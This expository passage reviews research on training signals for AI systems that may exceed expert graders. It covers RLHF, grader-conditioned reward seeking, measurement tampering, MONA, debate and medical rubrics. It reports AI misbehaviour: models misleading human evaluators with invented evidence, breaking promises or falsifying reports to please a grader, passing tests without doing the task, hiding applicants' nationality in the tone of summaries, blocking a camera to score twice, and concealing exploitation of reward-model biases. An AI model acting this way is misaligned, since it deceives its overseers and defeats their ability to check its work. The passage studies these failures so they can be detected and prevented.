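The simplest way to please an evaluator is **sycophancy**, or agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. Harris and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, one-digit additions along with a user's answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model had a false-positive rate of 47.4 percent and an accuracy of 52.6 percent, about as good as guessing. The sums were so easy that the errors probably didn't come from ignorance, but they could have come from a general habit of saying yes rather than from sycophancy.

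A model can more easily get a high rating for a wrong answer when the evaluator can't easily check it. Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers train the chatbot to earn high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model more convincing without making it more correct.

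In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model with two reward models, one based on general chatbot preferences and one on human judgments of this task. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct. The researchers had noticed that evaluators usually tried only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

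The table shows the percentage-point increase in three measures after training. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after.

| Task and reward | Answers approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 7.4 | 23.5 |
| Reading, task judgments | 6.0 | 15.6 | 24.1 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 |

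The share of answers that were actually correct barely rose. In the reading task, the model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story in the reading task. The model being trained received only a short opening section, which contained too little information to answer about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. Since it could rarely learn to answer correctly, it could earn more reward mainly by making its answers sound correct.

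Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preferences experiment with the full story, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and reward no longer rose without a gain in accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but not the whole difference from the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

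*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting off long texts is common in training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because people with limited time can't check long articles.

The reply is somewhat convincing when evaluators can't see the evidence, but the original paper presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning these restrictions. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They fit the theorems better than they fit the paper's title, because the model learned to answer correctly when the reward could depend on the truth and to persuade when it could not.

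The programming result is more reliable. Cut-off problem descriptions affected about a third of the prompts, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. The result is also closer to a case of shared error, because the evaluators all tended to try a few simple tests, and a model rewarded for passing such tests learned to write programs with faults that the tests missed.

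### Siding with the grader

A model that gives the answer its evaluator favours may have learned only which answers earn reward, without representing the evaluator. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their grader, the automated program that scores answers during training, and checked whether their behaviour changed to match.

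1. Write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model to predict the text of these documents, so that it absorbs the claims.
3. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour.

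If the documents described only the grader's preference, a helpful model might follow it because it inferred that its developers wanted the same thing. Giving the developers the opposite preference rules out this explanation. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

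| Version of the model | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader valued honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task done. Its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

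The researchers also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. Of the four tests the researchers examined most closely, two showed a clear rise in siding with the grader and two gave mixed results.

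Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests followed the grader's preference even more. When that preference changed, the share of programs that used a given coding style shifted by 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift grew from 2 to 15 points.

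To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built models that favoured the grader, the leadership or users. The method recovered the right preference for the first two. It worked less well for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to that model's incomplete training, but the result also makes a small lean towards the grader hard to interpret. The rise during training is more convincing than any single figure, because flaws in the documents would affect early and late versions alike. However, it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

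The experiment supports a premise of the evaluator-simulator argument, that training can produce models whose behaviour depends on their beliefs about the grader. It did not test whether such a model would knowingly repeat a factual error common in a profession.

### Naming the evaluator's flaw

If a model predicts its evaluator, developers might tell it to predict a better one. Harris and colleagues' method, evaluation-conditioned training, adds a description of the evaluator, including its known bias, to every training example. During use, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead.

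One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on political texts written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each text labelled by viewpoint. At test time the label was "UNBIASED", which was not used in training. An AI judge assessed how often the model treated opposing political requests even-handedly.

In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B judged the one-digit additions, and the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. Correcting a user's wrong sum always earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

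| Training | Even-handed political answers | False-positive rate, sums | Accuracy, sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Without descriptions | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| With mismatched descriptions | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| With correct descriptions | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Mismatched descriptions didn't help, so the improvement came from the descriptions' content, not the extra text. In the political experiment, the method undid less than half of the damage from the biased texts. Skipping that training would have left the model more even-handed, although the untrained model also refused requests more often. The judge and the model that wrote the training texts both came from Anthropic's Claude family, and Harris and colleagues warn that the judge may have favoured familiar writing.

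The results for sums varied widely across nine runs that differed only in their random starting point. Six runs learned to follow the description, and three stayed as sycophantic as before. The standard deviation of the false-positive rate was 15.8 percentage points.

The model also had more help with the sums than it would have with labels from a profession that has a blind spot. When the stated suggestibility was low, correcting a wrong sum earned more reward than agreeing with it, so the training data already included many cases that rewarded the truth, and the model only had to continue the trend. Labels from cardiologists who all follow the millimetre criteria show no such trend, and developers who don't know about the blind spot can't describe it.

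A hospital that suspected errors in the criteria could label its training data "read by the ST-elevation criteria" and later ask the model for "the result an angiogram would show". The model would have to infer that result from prior knowledge or from angiograms elsewhere in its training data. It might instead predict what cardiologists believe an angiogram would show, in which case it would still be predicting an evaluator's judgment, though a different evaluator's.

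### Reading a model's internal states

Developers can also look for a model's knowledge in its internal activations rather than in its answers. They usually use a **probe**, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a statement is true, like the one Burns and colleagues used. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used probes to detect false statements in a model's own output and, without using any labels, found directions in the activations that track truth.

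*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested probes on models trained, across 12 data sets, to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually found the right answer, and the best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. This shows that a model can store the right answer while giving a wrong one. But these models had learned the right answers before the researchers added the error, whereas a medical model may have learned a profession's mistake from the start.

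Wen and colleagues tested a probing method on their approval-trained models, whose errors nobody had planted. It did no better than chance, though it had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993. One possible reason is that a model given only the start of a story often lacks the information needed to identify its answer as wrong, so there is no sign of the error for a probe to detect.

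Researchers can also use probes to look for a model's internal representation of its evaluator. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

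Other researchers have built models with known hidden behaviors to test such tools. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a model that exploits predictable biases in reward models and conceals that it does so.

A probe also needs training labels, so it has the same problem as the reporter in the vault example. If a hospital trains a probe on its cardiologists' readings, the probe that fits best may detect the model's prediction of what a cardiologist would say. Training only on easy cases doesn't rule this out, because expert opinion matches the truth on those cases and a probe for either would fit the labels.

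A hospital might instead train one probe on the cardiologists' readings and another on well-established facts from other fields, then apply both to new ECGs. The second probe might not work on ECGs, but patients on whom the probes disagree would be good candidates for an angiogram.

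## Choosing a training signal for systems that exceed experts

A hospital can use an angiogram to settle a disagreement between its model and its cardiologists, but developers of more general AI systems often have no such test. They may want a system to write large programs, plan treatments or forecast elections, and its work eventually becomes too complicated for experts to grade reliably. The developers then need another training signal, and each of the main candidates has a weakness.

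| What earns the reward | What a model can learn from it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable result | Methods that no expert knows | The model passes the check without doing the task |
| Expert approval of each step | Plans that experts understand and endorse | Experts reject good steps they don't recognise |
| Expert judgment with an assistant's help | Answers that experts accept once they see the evidence | The assistant shares the experts' error or exploits it |

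### Results that need no expert

A computer can check a formal proof line by line or run a program on test inputs. A reward based on these checks doesn't depend on expert opinion, so a model can learn methods that experts would never have suggested, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Most questions have no automatic checker, but later events reveal the answers to some of them.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news. The model saw only articles published before a cut-off date and gave a probability p that the event would happen. Once the outcome was known, its reward was

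log p if the event happened, and log(1 − p) if it did not

Like the penalties in ordinary training, this rule rewards giving the event's true probability, even if every expert would have given a different figure. All the events happened after the model's original training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

The table shows results on 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Lower is better in both columns.

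| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before this training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B after this training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B without this training | 0.211 | 0.191 |

The original model scored hardly better than 0.25, which is what answering "50 percent" every time would score. After training, it beat a model with seven times as many parameters. Part of the gain is better calibration, which a model can improve without learning anything new about politics or business.

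Later systems also learn to look for evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had a model search a news archive and forecast the same event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. On one benchmark, the share of events for which its top choice was correct rose from 41.6 to 50.5 percent, and its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. On another, the score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. (Many of these questions have more than two possible answers, and the score adds up the errors for all of them, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.)

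*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Its small trained model scored 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 percent of the cost. A gap that small on 265 questions could easily be chance. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives better evidence that training on outcomes can make a model more accurate than pooled opinion. In that study, a group of seven trained models made a 10 percent return on simulated Polymarket bets. Market prices combine the opinions of many bettors, so a profit suggests that the models' forecasts contained information the prices did not reflect, although the total profit was only $52.

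Even with a good scoring rule, the training algorithm can distort the forecasts. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers with above-average rewards. The algorithm usually divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that this step can change the probability a model learns to report. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 80 percent. Under the Brier score, a small change in the forecast matters four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. The division removes that difference, and by their formula the model's new target is

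(0.8/0.2) / (0.8/0.2 + 0.2/0.8) = 94 percent

Once the model reports 94 percent, the target rises to 98 percent, and so on towards certainty. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) had warned that outcome training can push forecasts towards 0 or 100 percent. Ye and colleagues leave out the division. In their tests, keeping it made the probabilities worse but hardly changed which outcome the model ranked first.

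Resolved events are also a selective sample. Turtel and colleagues used another AI model to read later news and decide what had happened, and they discarded questions it couldn't resolve confidently. Their questions also resolved within days or weeks. A model trained this way gets no feedback on events that leave no clear public record. If the news outlets all misreport an event, its label will be wrong too.

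### Passing the check without doing the task

Suppose a developer asks for a function that adds two numbers and tests it on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A function that doubles the first number passes both tests (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*). NIST, the American standards agency, defines cheating on an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. More capable models can find more of these gaps, and some may interfere with the measurements themselves.

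Roger and colleagues built four data sets to test whether developers could detect such tampering. One consists of short computer programs based on the diamond-in-a-vault thought experiment. Each program puts a diamond in a vault, and commands from a robber and a protector then change the contents. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its description includes a diamond. In a "fake positive", all three indicate a diamond although it is gone. For example, the robber may have left an equally hard rock while other commands falsified the other two measurements.

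The detector learns from the measurements without access to the truth. Developers know that no tampering occurred in a trusted set of simple programs, so the measurements for those programs are correct. They don't know whether tampering occurred in the rest. Developers with a professional blind spot are in a similar position, because they know the truth only for the cases they understand.

One method trains a probe on a model's internal activations to recognise failed tampering, which has probably occurred when the measurements contradict one another. The probe may also recognise tampering that succeeded. On the vault programs, this method and three others beat simple baselines. On stories about an AI system that had to meet a profit target and sometimes deceived its auditor, the same method did best but still fell far short of a detector trained on the true labels. On the data set closest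 to everyday practice, programs that pass their tests but are wrong, no method closed much of the gap to such a detector. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, and a model that had learned to tamper during training might leave different traces.

An imperfect checker is usually safer if it is too strict than if it is too lenient. Rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a bad one teaches the model to repeat it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this with small language models and deliberately flawed checkers. As the checker's error increased, damage rose 2.3 times as steeply when the checker was too lenient as when it was too strict. An expert who shares the profession's blind spot is too lenient in the same sense, accepting a wrong answer every time it appears.

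### Approving each step

Developers can also reward the steps a model takes towards a result, which researchers call **process supervision**. It gives a model more detailed feedback than one reward at the end, but good step rewards are hard to design. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many designs, none of which worked. *KnowCoder-A1* (2025) penalised a system for plainly bad steps, such as queries that took too long, and the final results got worse. The paper suggests that the penalties discouraged attempts that would eventually have succeeded.

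*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses step rewards mainly for safety. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets cheating that takes more than one step. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the total of all later rewards, so a system can learn early actions that make later cheating possible. MONA trains each action only on its own reward. To keep the system from becoming short-sighted, that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

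In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The model earned a reward for writing correct tests, but not for making them thorough. The following invented numbers illustrate the incentive.

| Strategy | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tests, careless program | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Thorough tests, careful program | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

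Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they raise the total. Under MONA, the first step earns 1.0 either way, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy. In the actual experiment, ordinary training led to higher measured rewards than MONA but worse programs, as a separate set of high-quality tests showed, even though both methods used the same feedback.

A system trained with MONA can't learn good plans that its overseer fails to recognise. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to leading players, who later called it brilliant. A human overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

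Letting the approval depend on results is a possible compromise, but it can bring the cheating back. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when a rater based the approval on the summary alone. When the approval instead depended on whether a fixed copy of the model made the correct decision from the summary, the model again learned to encode nationality.

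Approval therefore has to reflect what the overseer expects, even where the overseer is wrong. Suppose an AI system at the hospital first decides whether to test an atypical patient and then writes the diagnosis. It earns 1 point if no later record contradicts the diagnosis and loses 0.1 points if it ordered the test. Sixty percent of these patients are ill, and one in ten of those it misses later returns with a recorded heart attack. If the system skips the test and writes "healthy", it averages 0.94 points. If it orders the test and writes the correct diagnosis, it earns 0.90. Training on results thus teaches the system to avoid tests that could prove it wrong.

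Under MONA, the system's only reward for its decision about testing would be a doctor's approval, so it would gain nothing by skipping a test that might contradict it. But a doctor who follows the millimetre criteria sees no reason to test these patients, so the system would again learn to skip the test. If the doctor knew the subtler signs, the system would learn to order the test.

MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, so a system trained with it could still become an evaluator simulator.

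Real overseers are also imperfect in other ways. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied a small simulated world in which a system is supposed to push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. With ordinary training, the system cheated in 91.5 percent of trials. With perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9 percent. With a learned model of that approval, it still never cheated but did the task properly in only 11.9 percent. The learned-model runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low figure may mostly reflect too little training.

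### Helping experts judge

Developers can help experts understand more of a system's plans, instead of restricting the system to plans they already understand. An AI critic can point out flaws in an answer, two AI systems can debate it, or a system can break a hard question into parts that a person can check. Researchers call such methods **scalable oversight**. These methods depend on people, or weaker AI models, recognising an error once it is pointed out.

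*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the judge worked alone, the stronger model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the stronger model also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without debate, 74.7 percent with it, and 77.3 percent after training on correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap.

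Keeping accuracy stable probably matters more than those two extra points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. But the critic can exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit objections to 150 words, which could prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

People are vulnerable to persuasive writing too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed a crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The researchers kept only rewrites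 that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less affected.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate did correct some mistaken beliefs about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For example, some judges believed that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate, but it did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

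Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 percent. In panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than those in a mistaken minority switched to the right one. This pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

One debater always argued for the truth, so not everyone involved shared these judges' errors. A profession's blind spot is harder to correct because the assistant may have learned from the same textbooks and labels. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) came closer to that situation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model was both author and critic, and the weaker one was the judge.

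| Author and critic | Judge | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The gains are in macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Neither of the last two figures is distinguishable from zero. In those two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer itself much less often once it had the critic's opinion. In the other three pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge, and the judge checked the critic's objections.

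Elasky and colleagues measured how accurate the critic and judge were, but not whether they made the same mistakes. Two equally accurate models can help each other if they err on different cases, but even a more accurate critic can't help with an error it shares. The results fit the expectation that a critic helps only when it has information the judge lacks. A critic trained on cardiologists' readings would not object to "no ST elevation, so no blockage", while one trained on angiograms might point to a subtler sign. Splitting the question into parts won't help either if the first part is whether there is ST elevation and a "no" ends the questioning.

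*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a judge that can't see the relevant evidence misses defects, and that acting automatically on its reports can introduce new ones. It recommends checking repairs with a method that neither the judge nor the system under review controls.

### Answers graded by physicians' rubrics

Medicine combines these difficulties, since few medical questions can be checked automatically, outcomes take time, and doctors share some errors. The usual compromise is a **rubric**, a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. OpenAI built the best-known example, HealthBench, with 262 doctors from 60 countries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it contains 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 grading points. An AI model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers and agrees with doctors about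 as well as doctors agree with one another.

OpenAI also had doctors write answers and edit the models' answers. Doctors who worked without a model scored lowest in the first round. Doctors could improve answers from models available in September 2024 by editing them, but by April 2025 the unedited answers from OpenAI's newest models outscored the doctors. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the test may favour AI.

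Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) made the comparison tougher in the next version, HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. They gave physicians from the relevant specialty unlimited time and web access, but a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians still scored higher. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the benchmark adjusts scores for length, so the model is less likely to have scored higher simply by writing more.

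A model can beat physicians on a test that physicians wrote because a rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and any one doctor will forget some of it. A model that reliably includes every point can outscore each doctor even without any knowledge beyond the profession's, much as Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists they were modeled on.

The same rubric can penalise a correct answer. Suppose it gives one point for each of ten statements about a patient with chest pain and no ST elevation. Nine are sound, and the tenth is that the patient can wait for an angiogram. If the artery is blocked, the tenth is wrong, so a correct answer scores 9 and an answer that includes the mistake scores 10. A model trained on these scores would learn to include the mistake.

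Researchers disagree about what should replace the doctors' opinions. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for not formally linking its rubrics to the strength of medical evidence, and generates rubrics from clinical guidelines instead. This should catch the mistakes of individual rubric authors. But guidelines still use the ST-elevation criteria, so a rubric based on them could contain the same tenth point.

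Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that guidelines are also an inadequate standard. They compare medical AI today with medicine before the 1990s, when doctors relied heavily on individual opinion and trials often measured blood values instead of survival. Among the recent general-purpose medical models they reviewed, only relatively small ones trained on health records had learned from real patients' treatments and what happened afterwards. They want developers to train and test models on such outcomes, and they want AI eventually to help write guidelines as well as follow them. Records of past treatment have the problems described earlier, since doctors choose whom to treat. Randomised experiments, which they also recommend, avoid that problem but cover far fewer questions.

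To test whether rubric scores predict patients' health, a hospital could run a trial that randomly assigns patients to doctors using one of two assistants with different scores, then compares recoveries and deaths. If 10 percent of patients did badly with one assistant and 9 percent with the other, the trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Smaller studies tend to measure something easier. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) describes a pilot study of an assistant that had been scored on HealthBench. Its main measure was how much time physicians felt they had saved, and physicians also answered questions about decision support and overall satisfaction. Those answers can't show whether a higher HealthBench score means better care.

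### Outcomes that come too late or never

Some tasks have no useful outcome during training. Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research, summaries of very long documents and trade-offs between values. It may also take decades to find out whether a treatment plan was right.

Developers could train on questions that resolve quickly and hope the skill carries over. Turtel and colleagues' model improved on questions from a different source, but those also resolved fairly soon. For debate, Elasky and colleagues call the transfer from checkable problems to vaguer ones a hypothesis that still needs testing.

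Other proposals get more information from reports that nobody can check. **Peer prediction** rewards people or models based on how their reports compare with others' reports. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) applies it to soil carbon content, on which a landowner's carbon credits depend. The owner might dry the soil to inflate the readings, and nobody observes the true value. Suppose drying adds s to one model's estimate and 3s to another's, and the two models report 22 and 26 grams of carbon per kilogram. Ignoring noise, s must be 2 and the true value must be 20.

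This works because drying affects the two models' estimates by different amounts, and someone has measured those amounts. If drying raised both estimates equally, no one could detect this shared error from the reports alone. Similarly, a hospital could use two groups of cardiologists to estimate a shared bias only if it knew how strongly the bias affects each group. It would need some verified cases to measure those effects.

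Farquhar and colleagues suggest devoting far more resources to approval. Since training can happen offline, the approval of a single step could come from a tournament, a research project or a prediction market, where people bet on whether the step will turn out well. The bets have to be settled eventually, even if the real outcome is decades away, so developers could draw a few steps at random, investigate them as thoroughly as possible and settle only the bets on those steps, much as a hospital audits a random sample of its experts' labels. If they investigated one step in 50 and multiplied its payouts by 50, bettors would have the same average incentive as if every step were investigated.

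This seems the most promising option when a thorough investigation can get much closer to the truth than an ordinary expert judgment, because it requires no assumption about how the experts' errors are related. It works less well for a plan whose effects nobody can observe for a century. The investigators could rely only on their own opinion, and bettors would earn the most by predicting that opinion.
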